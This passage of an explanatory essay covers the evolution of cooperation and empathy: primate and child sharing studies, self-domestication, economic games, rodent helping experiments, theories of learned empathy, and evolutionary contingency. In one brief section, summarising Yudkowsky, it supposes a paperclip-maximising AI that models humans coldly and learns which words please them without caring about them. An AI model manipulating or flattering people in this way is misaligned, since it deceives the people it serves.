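The chimpanzees worked for grapes, one of which landed on a see-saw. When only one chimpanzee could tip the see-saw, it took the grape for itself in 98 per cent of trials. When it could not get the grape for itself, it gave it to its partner in 17 per cent of trials. Working together made no significant difference in either case. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* describes a later experiment in which a chimpanzee with food could choose between a helper and a bystander. The one standing closer tended to get more food, whether or not it had helped.

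However, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* that chimpanzees would help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* points out that chimpanzees mostly beg from their friends, so experiments that pair them arbitrarily may underestimate how much they share.

Children also don't always share fairly after working together. In *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, children tidied up either with a puppet or on their own, then divided nine stickers while the puppet was away. They kept 5.4 on average after working together and 5.7 after working alone. Their fairness may therefore depend partly on the partner being present. Hamann and colleagues tested only German children, whose parents and teachers could have taught them to share.

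Tomasello's account doesn't easily explain why these abilities begin to appear in infancy if they evolved for hunting. Tomasello and colleagues first replied that adult skills take time to develop, but Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera accept that this was inadequate, because children have the skills many years before they would hunt. They now combine the two accounts, proposing that babies evolved social skills to win care and adults extended those skills to foraging. The combined account fits the evidence better than either account alone, but it is harder to test.

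### Getting rid of bullies

Partners can share peacefully only if the strongest does not take everything. In many primate groups, dominant males take more food and father more young. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that men in nomadic hunter-gatherer bands join forces to intimidate, expel or kill anyone who tries to dominate them. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* describes his view that weapons allowed weaker men to kill a stronger one, and that an ability to share intentions, perhaps through language, allowed them to act together.

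If violent men died young, selection would have favoured calmer temperaments, with less reactive aggression (angry violence in response to a threat or provocation, as opposed to a planned attack). Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, calls this self-domestication. Over the last 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* evolved shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes, changes also found in domesticated mammals. Wrangham thinks that other human species did not change in this way, so the cause should be something only our species had. He favours language good enough for people to plot together.

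Chimpanzees also gang up to kill members of their own group. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* cites a rate of roughly 200 such killings a year per 100,000 chimpanzees. Wrangham acknowledges in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that Boehm's hypothesis is therefore incomplete. He thinks humans differ in having learned to kill a dominant male safely. People who can talk can agree on whom to attack and when, so none of them has to face him alone.

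The idea that selection against aggression changes other traits draws heavily on an experiment with foxes. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing those least fearful and aggressive toward people. Within about ten generations, some had floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. The anthropologist Brian Hare and colleagues later found that kits from the tame line followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, though nobody had bred them for it. But Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for tameness and unusual coats, so some of the changes may predate the experiment. This criticism affects the pointing result less, because that result does not depend on the foxes' looks.

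Hare also thinks that bonobos domesticated themselves. They are more tolerant around food than chimpanzees, and *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* reports that they form coalitions that include members of other groups. They do this without weapons or language. Females hold much of the power in bonobo groups, which may be another way to restrain aggressive males. But *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that one group of adult bonobos failed two tests of unprompted giving, including the one with the board and handle. A gentler temperament may make animals tolerant of strangers without making them generous.

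There is little direct evidence of ancient executions. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham as writing that it is impossible to measure how common they were. The killers already had to trust one another, so executions cannot explain how cooperation began. Because executions favour people who can plan violence calmly, they would do little to prevent raids on other groups.

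### What people offer a stranger

The ultimatum game measures how adults treat someone they cannot identify. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on an offer close to zero. According to *Know your neighbor*, proposers usually offer 25 to 50 per cent, and the second player typically rejects offers below 20 per cent.

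Most of the early players were university students in rich countries. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, report games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely rejected low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

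No society behaved as pure self-interest would predict. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier summary of the project, reports that offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation, as it does in whaling. Individuals' wealth, age or sex did not explain how they played.

A second project brought the total to 24 societies. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reports that people in societies more involved in markets divided money more evenly with strangers, even in games where nobody could punish them. The pattern held after researchers controlled for income, education, community size and other factors. Taking part in markets may make people fairer to strangers, but markets may also spread more easily where people are already fair. A study of 57 Ethiopian communities suggests that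 the pattern does not arise simply because fairer people move to places with markets.

Other researchers doubt that the games measure anything so stable. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer, the Tsimane' of Bolivia gave 32 per cent on average in one study and 5.9 per cent in another. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* suggests possible reasons, including that the second study used a smaller sum and that players in the first also played other games. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, show that offers can change greatly when players are given a story to explain the exchange, for example that one of them is a banker changing the other's currency.

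Hardship also affects how generous people are. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull made the Ik of Uganda notorious for selfishness in 1972, but he had lived with them during a famine. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* finds that they now give about as much in the dictator game as people elsewhere.

The games therefore give little reason to think humans have a fixed level of generosity toward strangers. People everywhere seem able to learn local rules about sharing and to care about following them, but the rules differ on how much to give and whether a stranger is owed anything. The games alone cannot show that this ability is inherited, because every adult who played had grown up among such rules. Stronger evidence that it is inherited comes from how early children begin to share and cooperate, and from how differently chimpanzees behave.

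### The human ingredients

Several other species have one or two of the ingredients in these accounts. Hrdy and Burkart note that animals other than the parents help raise young in many social insects, about 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals. Wolves and lions eat prey too large for one animal to guard. None of these species cooperates with strangers as people can, so the combination probably mattered more than any single ingredient. Of the five ingredients, shared care and large prey are the most general, and language is the most specific to our ancestry.

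| Ingredient | General pressure | Peculiar to our ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless infants | Young that need more than their mother can provide make helpers valuable, although many rodents have helpless young and no helpers. | Babies with large brains had to pass through a birth canal that upright walking had narrowed. |
| Shared care | It has evolved many times, especially where food supplies are unpredictable. | It arose in an ape that already had a large brain and a long childhood. |
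| Weapons that equalise strength | Bullying is risky wherever the weak can kill the strong. Venom might have the same effect. | Human ancestors had hands free to carry and use weapons. |
| Big game | Food that one individual cannot catch or defend rewards those who work with others. | A drying climate and competition from monkeys may have pushed an ape that ate mostly plants toward meat. |
| Language | Many social animals benefit from signals that help them coordinate. | Only humans are known to have language that can spread reputations, state rules and plan an attack. |

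## How empathy works and where it came from

Some parts of empathy are much older than humans. A mouse, for example, becomes stressed when its cagemate is in pain. Shared childcare, big-game hunting and resistance to bullies may explain why human ancestors came to care so much about one another, but they don't explain the mouse's response. Researchers disagree about how much of empathy animals inherit and how much they learn.

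### From contagion to concern

Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed the best-known account of how empathy works in 2002. In their perception-action model, perceiving another animal's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which triggers a matching response. Someone who watches a needle go into a stranger's arm may tense up, and their heart may beat faster, before they have time to think about it.

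De Waal and Preston later compared empathy to a set of Russian dolls. The innermost doll is this matching mechanism, which produces emotional contagion. The next is concern for the other animal, which may lead to consolation. The outermost is perspective-taking, which lets a helper work out what the other needs. A monkey that becomes frightened because its companion is frightened shows only the first. If it also grooms the companion, it shows the second. If it works out what the companion is afraid of and removes the threat, it shows the third. In this model, the outer dolls evolved around the inner ones and still depend on them.

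In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) object that one layer can occur without the others. Some psychopaths are very good at working out what others think and feel but have little concern for them. An anaesthetist can notice a patient's fear and calm the patient without feeling afraid. Preston and colleagues have replied that people with narcissistic personality disorder can still feel affective empathy, only less of it or with less motivation. But this does not show that they rely on it whenever they work out what someone thinks or feels.

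Newen and colleagues prefer to give each species a profile. They rate an ability 0 if absent, 2 if weak and 4 if strong. The table averages their ratings on three of their five dimensions. Social coordination includes consoling, cooperating, returning favours and helping even when it disadvantages the helper.

| | Noticing others' feelings | Taking others' perspective | Social coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
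| Rats and mice | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Dogs and wolves | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Ravens, crows and jays | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The ratings are judgements based on the best evidence from any species in each group, so small differences mean little. But rats and mice score low for perspective-taking, which is striking because researchers have studied contagion and helping most closely in these animals.

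### Parental care and oxytocin

De Waal thought that the mechanisms of empathy began with mammal mothers' care for their young. A mother who is distressed by her baby's cries has a reason to find out what is wrong and stop it. Selection could later have extended the same response to mates, relatives and allies. As National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* explains, a maternal origin might also account for signs of greater empathy in females of several species. Darwin similarly suggested that social feeling grew out of the affections between parents and young.

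The hormone oxytocin is part of the evidence, because it is involved in both maternal care and social bonds. Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, console distressed companions. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated familiar voles, gave one mild electric shocks and then reunited them. The other vole groomed the shocked one more than it groomed a companion that had only been away. *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that the consolers' fear and anxiety also rose or fell to match their companions'. The behaviour depends on oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, according to *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake*. This region is also active when people see someone else in pain.

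Other caring behaviour may depend on a different hormone. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected the main pain-causing substance in bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not easily groom itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the sore spot. The cagemate did this less when the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, so it was responding to the pain. When a transparent divider kept the two apart, the cagemate had more stress hormone in its blood. A drug that blocked its stress response reduced its grooming. The cagemate therefore seems to have given care because it shared the other mouse's distress, and giving care seems to have relieved that distress.

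Mice without one receptor for the hormone vasopressin gave less care, while mice unable to make oxytocin behaved normally. Fadok (2026), in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, warns that mice born without oxytocin may compensate as they develop, and that grooming is not the same as human empathy. Still, the result suggests that oxytocin is not the only hormone behind care. The two hormones are chemically similar and arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated.

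Fish complicate the parental-care hypothesis. Zebrafish often freeze when they see other zebrafish in alarm. In 2023 Ibukun Akinrinade, Rui Oliveira and colleagues reported that fish lacking oxytocin or its receptors did not catch this fear, and that giving oxytocin to fish that could not make it restored the response. But zebrafish do not look after their young. If their contagion has the same origin as ours, it is older than mammalian care and must have begun for some other reason, perhaps because fish that take fright when their neighbours do escape predators sooner. Parental care would then explain concern better than it explains contagion.

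### Rats that free their cagemates

*Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) looked for concern in animals by putting a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked inside a small restrainer. The free rat could let it out by tipping over the door, but had not been trained to do so. The pairs had one session a day for 12 days. Of 30 free rats, 23 became regular openers, after about a week on average. Of 40 rats whose restrainer was empty or held a toy rat, only five did. All six females with a trapped cagemate became openers, compared with 17 of 24 males.

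In another test, a second restrainer held five chocolate chips. By the second week the rats opened both doors equally quickly, and in about half of all trials the freed cagemate got some of the chocolate. The free rats ate 3.5 chips on average, compared with 4.8 when they had no cagemate to free.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected that the free rats may simply have wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by testing nine rats with a restrainer that opened into a separate arena. The rats kept freeing their cagemates for weeks, although they could not join them, and eventually stopped opening the restrainer when it was empty. But all nine had first learned to open the door when opening it brought them company. Newen and colleagues cite a later experiment by Heslin and Brown in which rats did not help if they could not meet the other rat afterwards.

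More recent results are mixed. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review mainly about ants, describes rats that opened a door to let another rat out of water, even though the freed rat escaped into a chamber they could not reach. But it also describes a follow-up in which rats that had freed cagemates kept opening restrainers just as often and as quickly when these were empty. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the restrainer door. The rats then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than when the restrainer was empty.

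*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, a 2016 paper by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, offers the strongest reply to Silberberg. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a restrainer to get chocolate but did not free a trapped cagemate. If they had only wanted company, they should have opened both. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats opened a door for a rat standing in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry.

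Silberberg and others have since questioned whether being trapped is distressing. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, repeatedly locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes and found that they kept going back into it. But hamsters may feel differently about tubes than rats do. In the 2011 experiment, 15 per cent of the recordings made with a trapped rat contained alarm calls, compared with 3 to 5 per cent of those made with an empty restrainer or a toy.

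A wish for company is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Distress seems to matter, but Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept that a rat may open the door to end its own distress, and the drug result fits that explanation as well as it fits sympathy. Researchers could try to separate the two by giving the free rat an easy way to leave. A rat that only wanted relief could go, while one that wanted its cagemate to be free would have a reason to stay.

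### Mice with an unconscious companion

In early 2025 three laboratories reported that mice try to rouse companions under anaesthetic. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* describes how Li Zhang's team in California first noticed this by accident. The mice sniff and groom their companion, then bite its mouth and pull out its tongue. According to ScienceAlert, mice pulled out the tongue in half of cases. In 80 per cent of cases they also removed an object that the researchers had placed in the companion's mouth, but they ignored objects placed in its rectum or genitals.

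In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ten anaesthetised mice with a bystander got back on their feet sooner than nine left alone. The researchers also found that pinching an anaesthetised mouse's tongue woke it sooner, but pinching a paw or its back did not. They traced a nerve pathway from the tongue to a part of the brain that controls arousal.

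Whether the mice mean to help is much less certain. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (Arakawa, 2025) points out that the California team laid unconscious and dead mice on their backs but "sleeping" ones on their bellies. The bystanders pulled the tongues of the unconscious and dead mice and mostly ignored the sleepers, so they may have been reacting to an odd posture and an open mouth, which invites grooming. Cao's mice, by contrast, did not pull the tongues of dead companions. Peggy Mason, who worked on the rat experiment, thinks the mice were disturbed and curious but not attempting a rescue.

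The mice had never met an unconscious companion before, so they probably didn't learn the response from earlier rescues. Ben-Ami Bartal sees it as evidence of an innate circuit for helping. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* reports that the helpers are distressed at first and become calmer as they act. Selection could favour the response because it wakes relatives, even if no mouse understands what it is doing. But wild mice would have to come across unconscious companions often enough for this to matter.

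### Is emotional matching learned?

According to the perception-action model, animals inherit a tendency to match one another's emotions. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, argues that they learn to do it. She thinks they learn it in the same way that a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell.

A distressed baby hears itself cry and learns to associate the sound with the feeling, so another baby's cry brings the feeling back. Facial expressions are harder to learn because babies cannot see their own faces, but adults imitate babies' expressions. In studies that Heyes cites, Western babies spent about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During that time, the baby's and caregiver's behaviour matched about once a minute, and 79 per cent of these matches occurred because the adult had copied the baby. People also learn from reacting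 to the same events, as when football fans see one another wince at a missed goal.

Contagious crying may be learned, even though its appearance within days of birth suggests that it is inherited. Newborns cry more at the cries of other newborns than at those of older babies, which sound less like their own. If babies learn the response from hearing themselves cry, it should be strongest to cries like their own, but there is no obvious reason for an inherited response to others' distress to be stronger for newborns' cries. In one study, newborns cried most at recordings of themselves. Another found the opposite, which Heyes attributes to the novelty of the other babies' cries.

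Heyes also cites experiments in which rats reacted fearfully to another rat's electric shock only if they had been shocked before. *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task* makes a weaker claim, that observers freeze more intensely if they have previously been shocked. If rats that have never been shocked also freeze a little, they must have inherited the response or learned it from other frightening events.

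Experience affects whom rats help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of another strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with a different strain later helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. These rats therefore had no inborn preference for rats that were genetically like them. But the perception-action model also allows for effects of familiarity, so these findings do not settle how the matching itself arises.

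Heyes's strongest evidence comes from a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues. Volunteers experienced something pleasant while watching another person in distress. After only 16 trials, their faces and bodily reactions showed indifference or even pleasure at the other person's distress. Learning can override emotional matching, but that doesn't prove learning created it, since people can also learn to enjoy bitter tastes that babies reject.

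Three kinds of evidence could help decide between the two accounts. The most direct test would be to raise animals that never hear a distress call, including their own, while they are distressed. If they still reacted with distress the first time they heard one, Heyes would be wrong about that response. Researchers could also test whether people or animals learn matching associations faster than mismatched ones, which would suggest an inherited bias. Heyes has found no evidence of one. Finally, if matching is learned, babies whose caregivers copy them less should catch fewer emotions. The children of depressed mothers fit this prediction, but they also share their mothers' genes, so adopted children would be a better test.

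On Heyes's account, emotional contagion needs only animals that show their emotions, notice when others show theirs, often feel the same emotion at the same time and learn by association. Many social species on other planets might meet those conditions without any selection for empathy. But contagion would then also depend on upbringing, and would not by itself lead to concern for others.

### What became of mirror neurons

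Mirror neurons are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers in Parma, Italy, discovered them in macaques in the early 1990s, and others have since recorded similar cells in human patients. For some years, mirror neurons were a popular explanation of empathy, language and much else.

Researchers now give mirror neurons a smaller role. In a later review, Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons help people copy movements and tell similar actions apart, such as two kinds of grip, but are not directly involved in working out what someone intends. Experience can also change the mirror response in these areas. Repeatedly seeing one movement while making another can weaken or even reverse it.

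The evidence for mirroring of emotions is more limited. The anterior insula, a region deep in the brain, is active both when people feel disgust and when they see a disgusted face, and damage to it can impair people's ability to feel disgust and to recognize it in others. When Heyes set out her theory, she noted that nobody had tested whether such areas acquire their mirror properties through learning. Newen and colleagues conclude that no single brain network underlies empathy. Contagion relies heavily on processes related to mirror neurons, while perspective-taking relies more on other regions. Mirror neurons are poor evidence that evolution produced a brain system specifically for empathy.

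### Predicting others by simulating them

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) relies on mirror neurons in its argument about why humans feel for one another and why other minds might not. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by simulating them, and "sympathy" to mean feeling what they feel and wanting them to feel better.

He argues that brains are too complex for anyone to learn to predict one from scratch within a lifetime. But humans already have a similar brain of their own, so they can put it into roughly the state they think the other person is in and see what it does. Once brains worked this way, a small change would have been enough to make the observer care about the simulated feeling, so that they were hurt by a relative's pain and pleased by the relative's joy.

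Selection could have favoured that change because it led people to help relatives, and later allies, in many different situations. A vampire bat might manage with a specific urge to feed its friends, but someone who winces when a friend winces will also avoid insulting them and help them when they are ill. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did not produce a more precise design, such as an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, because that would have required a full definition of "wanting", whereas the machinery for simulation already existed.

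A mind that predicted others without putting itself into a similar state would not have this machinery. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could build a separate model of a human, much as an engineer models a machine. It might learn exactly which words would please people without feeling anything for them.

Yudkowsky is less pessimistic about evolved aliens. He thinks sympathy may exist in "some significant fraction" of intelligent alien species, because mirror neurons seem like something that could evolve more than once. Species without sympathy might still trade with us and keep treaties out of fear of reprisal, just as some animals on Earth cooperate with no known empathy. But he thinks they would never be our friends and would treat one another the same way.

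The argument is more convincing about why simulation could lead to sympathy than about how often it would. If Heyes is right that experience creates mirror responses, any social animal that learns by association might develop them, which would support Yudkowsky's argument about aliens. But such animals would still have to take the short step from simulating others to caring about them, and it is not obvious that selection would usually favour it.

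### Does a learning brain get empathy free?

Beren Millidge thinks that brains like ours take this step by default. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he starts from the fact that an animal can't try everything to find out how good or bad it is. Its brain has to learn from a limited number of rewards and punishments, then guess the value of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones.

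A brain also saves effort by using overlapping concepts for itself and others, such as "me in pain" and "you in pain". A brain that has learned that its own pain is bad will therefore tend to treat another's pain as bad too. Millidge calls this a mistaken generalisation, but thinks that evolution could build on it. His theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble the observer, and at least some empathy in nearly all mammals. He suggests that an AI that learned in a similar way might also come to care about people.

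Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would correct the mistake. A child who loves tofu may expect to enjoy feta because it looks similar, but will probably stop expecting this after the first bite. Similarly, someone who watches a friend, Ahmed, eat tofu tastes nothing and stays hungry. The brain soon learns that "Ahmed eating tofu" brings no reward, even though it shares many features with "me eating tofu". If empathy were only a mistake of this kind, it would fade early in childhood. Since it lasts, Byrnes concludes that some evolved mechanism must sustain it.

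He agrees with Millidge that babies may briefly feel good when they see someone else being hugged, and that the concepts of being hugged and seeing someone else hugged still overlap even after the brain has learned to value the two situations differently. An evolved mechanism could use that overlap to recognise what another person feels.

Millidge replied to Byrnes in an online discussion that people do often become less sensitive to others' feelings with experience. When they don't, he thinks the brain may use another mechanism to reward or punish them for the shared feeling, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He thereby concedes much of Byrnes's point, because empathy would then arise without a special mechanism but need one to last. Byrnes allows that the brain may be slow to unlearn a needless flinch, because flinching does so little harm. Slow unlearning could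 explain why adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, but not why people make great sacrifices for others.

Heyes's theory has a similar difficulty. If a baby often heard crying while it was content, the association between the sound and distress should weaken. Frequent shared experiences might renew the association, so emotional contagion would be easier to maintain in species that face danger together.

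The mouse experiments give Byrnes some support. Geng and colleagues found that the neurons with vasopressin receptors connect to a brain region involved in reward. Stimulating this connection made mice groom their companions and prefer the place where the stimulation happened. Care may therefore continue partly because it is rewarding in itself. But the circuit might also serve other social behaviour, and Fadok notes that researchers have not yet shown that humans have an equivalent.

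### Turning empathy off

Empathy would often be a disadvantage in a fight or a competition, and people can suppress it. Millidge describes a study that used magnetic sensors to track brain activity in Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents. At first, both groups responded to pain in members of either group. Their response to the other group then fell, while their response to their own group grew. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the brain first produced an empathic response to everyone and then inhibited it for outsiders.

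Such inhibition must depend partly on learning, because people aren't born knowing who their enemies are. It also allows parochial altruism, which combines generosity within a group with hostility to outsiders, to work in a species that feels empathy.

Rivalry may even reverse empathy. When two people compete for a prize, one person's disappointment often comes with the other's success. Englis and colleagues used this kind of pairing to make volunteers react with pleasure to someone else's distress. A species whose members competed constantly might therefore learn to enjoy one another's suffering, even if it had the same capacity for learning as humans.

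### Counting the origins

Humans, apes, dogs and rats all show empathic behaviour, but together they count as only one piece of evidence that evolution tends to produce it, because they are all mammals that inherited similar brains and hormones from common ancestors. If zebrafish catch fear from one another through the same oxytocin system, the shared origin goes back more than 400 million years, and zebrafish are part of the same case.

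Later additions to empathy, such as consolation, may have evolved separately in different lineages. Ravens and chimpanzees both comfort the losers of fights, though their lineages split more than 300 million years ago. Both would have built consolation on hormones and basic brain structures they already shared, so it is some evidence that animals with this inheritance can readily evolve concern, but much weaker evidence about animals without it.

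## Judging whether a trait would evolve again

It is hard to know how much to infer from the fact that ravens and chimpanzees both console others, because the two lineages already had so much in common. Biologists face the same difficulty whenever they ask whether the history of life could have gone differently, and much of what they have learned also applies to cooperation and empathy.

### Replaying the tape of life

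In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some point and letting it run again. He suggested starting in the seas of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that preserves strange animals from soon after the main animal groups arose. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes Gould as writing that if every replay resembled the original, what happened "pretty much had to occur".

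Gould expected the replays to differ. Most of the Burgess body plans disappeared, and he thought the rest survived more through luck than better design. The philosopher Rachell Powell explained his reasoning in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Everything later in an embryo's growth comes to depend on the earliest steps, so a mutation that alters those steps disrupts the whole animal. Evolution can then only modify the body plans that happened to survive. Much later, an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, which gave mammals the opportunity to diversify. Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays.

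Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould used the word "contingency" both for chance events and for dependence on something else. A trait can depend on something else without being a matter of chance. If empathy evolves only in species that care for their young, it depends on parental care, but it might still be almost certain to evolve wherever parental care exists.

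Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had drawn on, reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that very few of the possible designs work, so evolution keeps finding the same ones. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, although their last common ancestor, which lived about 550 million years ago, did not. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times. According to the University of Cambridge, his book *The Runes of Evolution* calls limbs, brains and intelligence "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet, and he thinks something analogous to a human is likely too. Conway Morris (2024) adds eusociality to the list in *Meeting the Aliens*. He admits that his view makes the failure to find any aliens very strange.

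He also says that even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the galaxy would contain a great many intelligent species like us. That may be true, but a large number of successes does not make any particular attempt likely to succeed. Predicting what the next intelligent species would be like requires knowing the proportion of attempts that succeed.

Lists of convergent traits don't show what proportion of lineages facing the same conditions evolved the trait. Blount, Lenski and Losos note that biologists rarely know, for example, how many lineages faced the same conditions as the sabre-toothed cats and never evolved sabre teeth. Some kinds of animals, such as elephants, chameleons, platypuses and hominins, evolved only once. Even lineages that do the same job may do it differently. Woodpeckers get grubs out of wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur,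 uses chiselling teeth and a long finger. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and the animals that evolved in their place were moas, flightless wrens and a bat that forages on the ground, rather than animals that looked like deer and mice.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment. Conway Morris, in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, treats work on fast-breeding bacteria as the best approximation to it. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that it can later revive. By 2021 the experiment had passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

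All 12 populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, often through mutations in the same genes, though rarely through the same change in the DNA. But only one has evolved the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The flasks contain about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, which the bacteria eat. After about 31,500 generations, a few cells in one flask began to use the citrate, and by 33,000 generations their improved descendants dominated the population.

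Citrate use might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population happened to have. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use returned only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had made it more likely.

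In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted a copy of the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different stages of the experiment to find out what had changed. In the ancestor and other early bacteria, the mutation seems to have raised fitness by 1 or 2 per cent. But at that stage many other mutations raised fitness more by improving growth on glucose, and cells with those mutations would have driven the citrate users extinct. In typical bacteria from between 10,000 and 20,000 generations, the citrate mutation lowered fitness by about 5 per cent. By 29,000 generations it raised fitness by 2.4 per cent, and few better mutations remained.

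A trait can be useful and possible to evolve from the start and still take 15 years to appear, because selection favours whatever helps most at the time. Sympathy could be useful to an intelligent species and never evolve if selection kept favouring simpler ways of cooperating.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the experiment shows contingency. When they gave *E. coli* only citrate to live on, it evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so within two weeks under Lenski's procedure when they moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a defective gene that makes it harder to profit from citrate. They used a different strain, and they think that with it all 12 flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. They also estimate that about one cell in 100 trillion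 would acquire both mutations that Lenski's strain needed, and that about 100 trillion cells had lived in the population by the time it evolved citrate use, so one success is roughly what we would expect by chance.

That estimate doesn't explain why the revived populations succeeded only when they came from later ancestors. Leon and colleagues had also answered the point about speed by explaining that where other cells cannot grow at all, any ability to use citrate is an advantage, and cells that use glucose better are no longer competitors. The two sets of results are compatible if citrate use is nearly certain to evolve under strong selection and unlikely to evolve under weak selection. If the outcome depended on a broken gene in the strain Lenski happened to choose, it depended on an accident of ancestry, which is close to what Gould meant.

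Selection can also erase the effects of history. Researchers took bacteria from all 12 populations after 2,000 generations and fed them maltose, another sugar. At first some grew much better than others, but after 1,000 generations on maltose they all grew about equally well. Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed 51 such studies, together with comparisons of wild species, and concluded that close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways, while lineages that have been separated for longer do so less often.

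### Which repetitions count

This pattern weakens many arguments from convergence. Close relatives inherit the same genes and the same way of building a body, which makes some changes easier than others. When they evolve the same trait, this shows what that inheritance tends to produce, but the inheritance itself may have arisen only once. Powell objects in *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution* that defenders of convergence have grouped such cases with repetitions that have quite different causes.

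Eusociality, for example, evolved about nine times among bees, wasps and ants, but they are close relatives with the same unusual genetics, so a tenth origin among them would tell us little about life elsewhere. Its origins in termites and naked mole-rats are more informative because those animals started from very different bodies and ways of life. Knowing which genes were involved also helps. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits may evolve through different genetic mechanisms. If two lineages evolved the same trait through different genes, shared ancestry is less likely to explain the resemblance.

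According to Powell, complex minds meet this stricter standard because brains that guide active bodies evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in the molluscs that include octopuses and squid. These lineages are not fully independent, since all three inherited nerve cells, and many of the genes that help build them, from a common ancestor. We can therefore learn more from them about how animals tend to evolve than about life that never had nerves.

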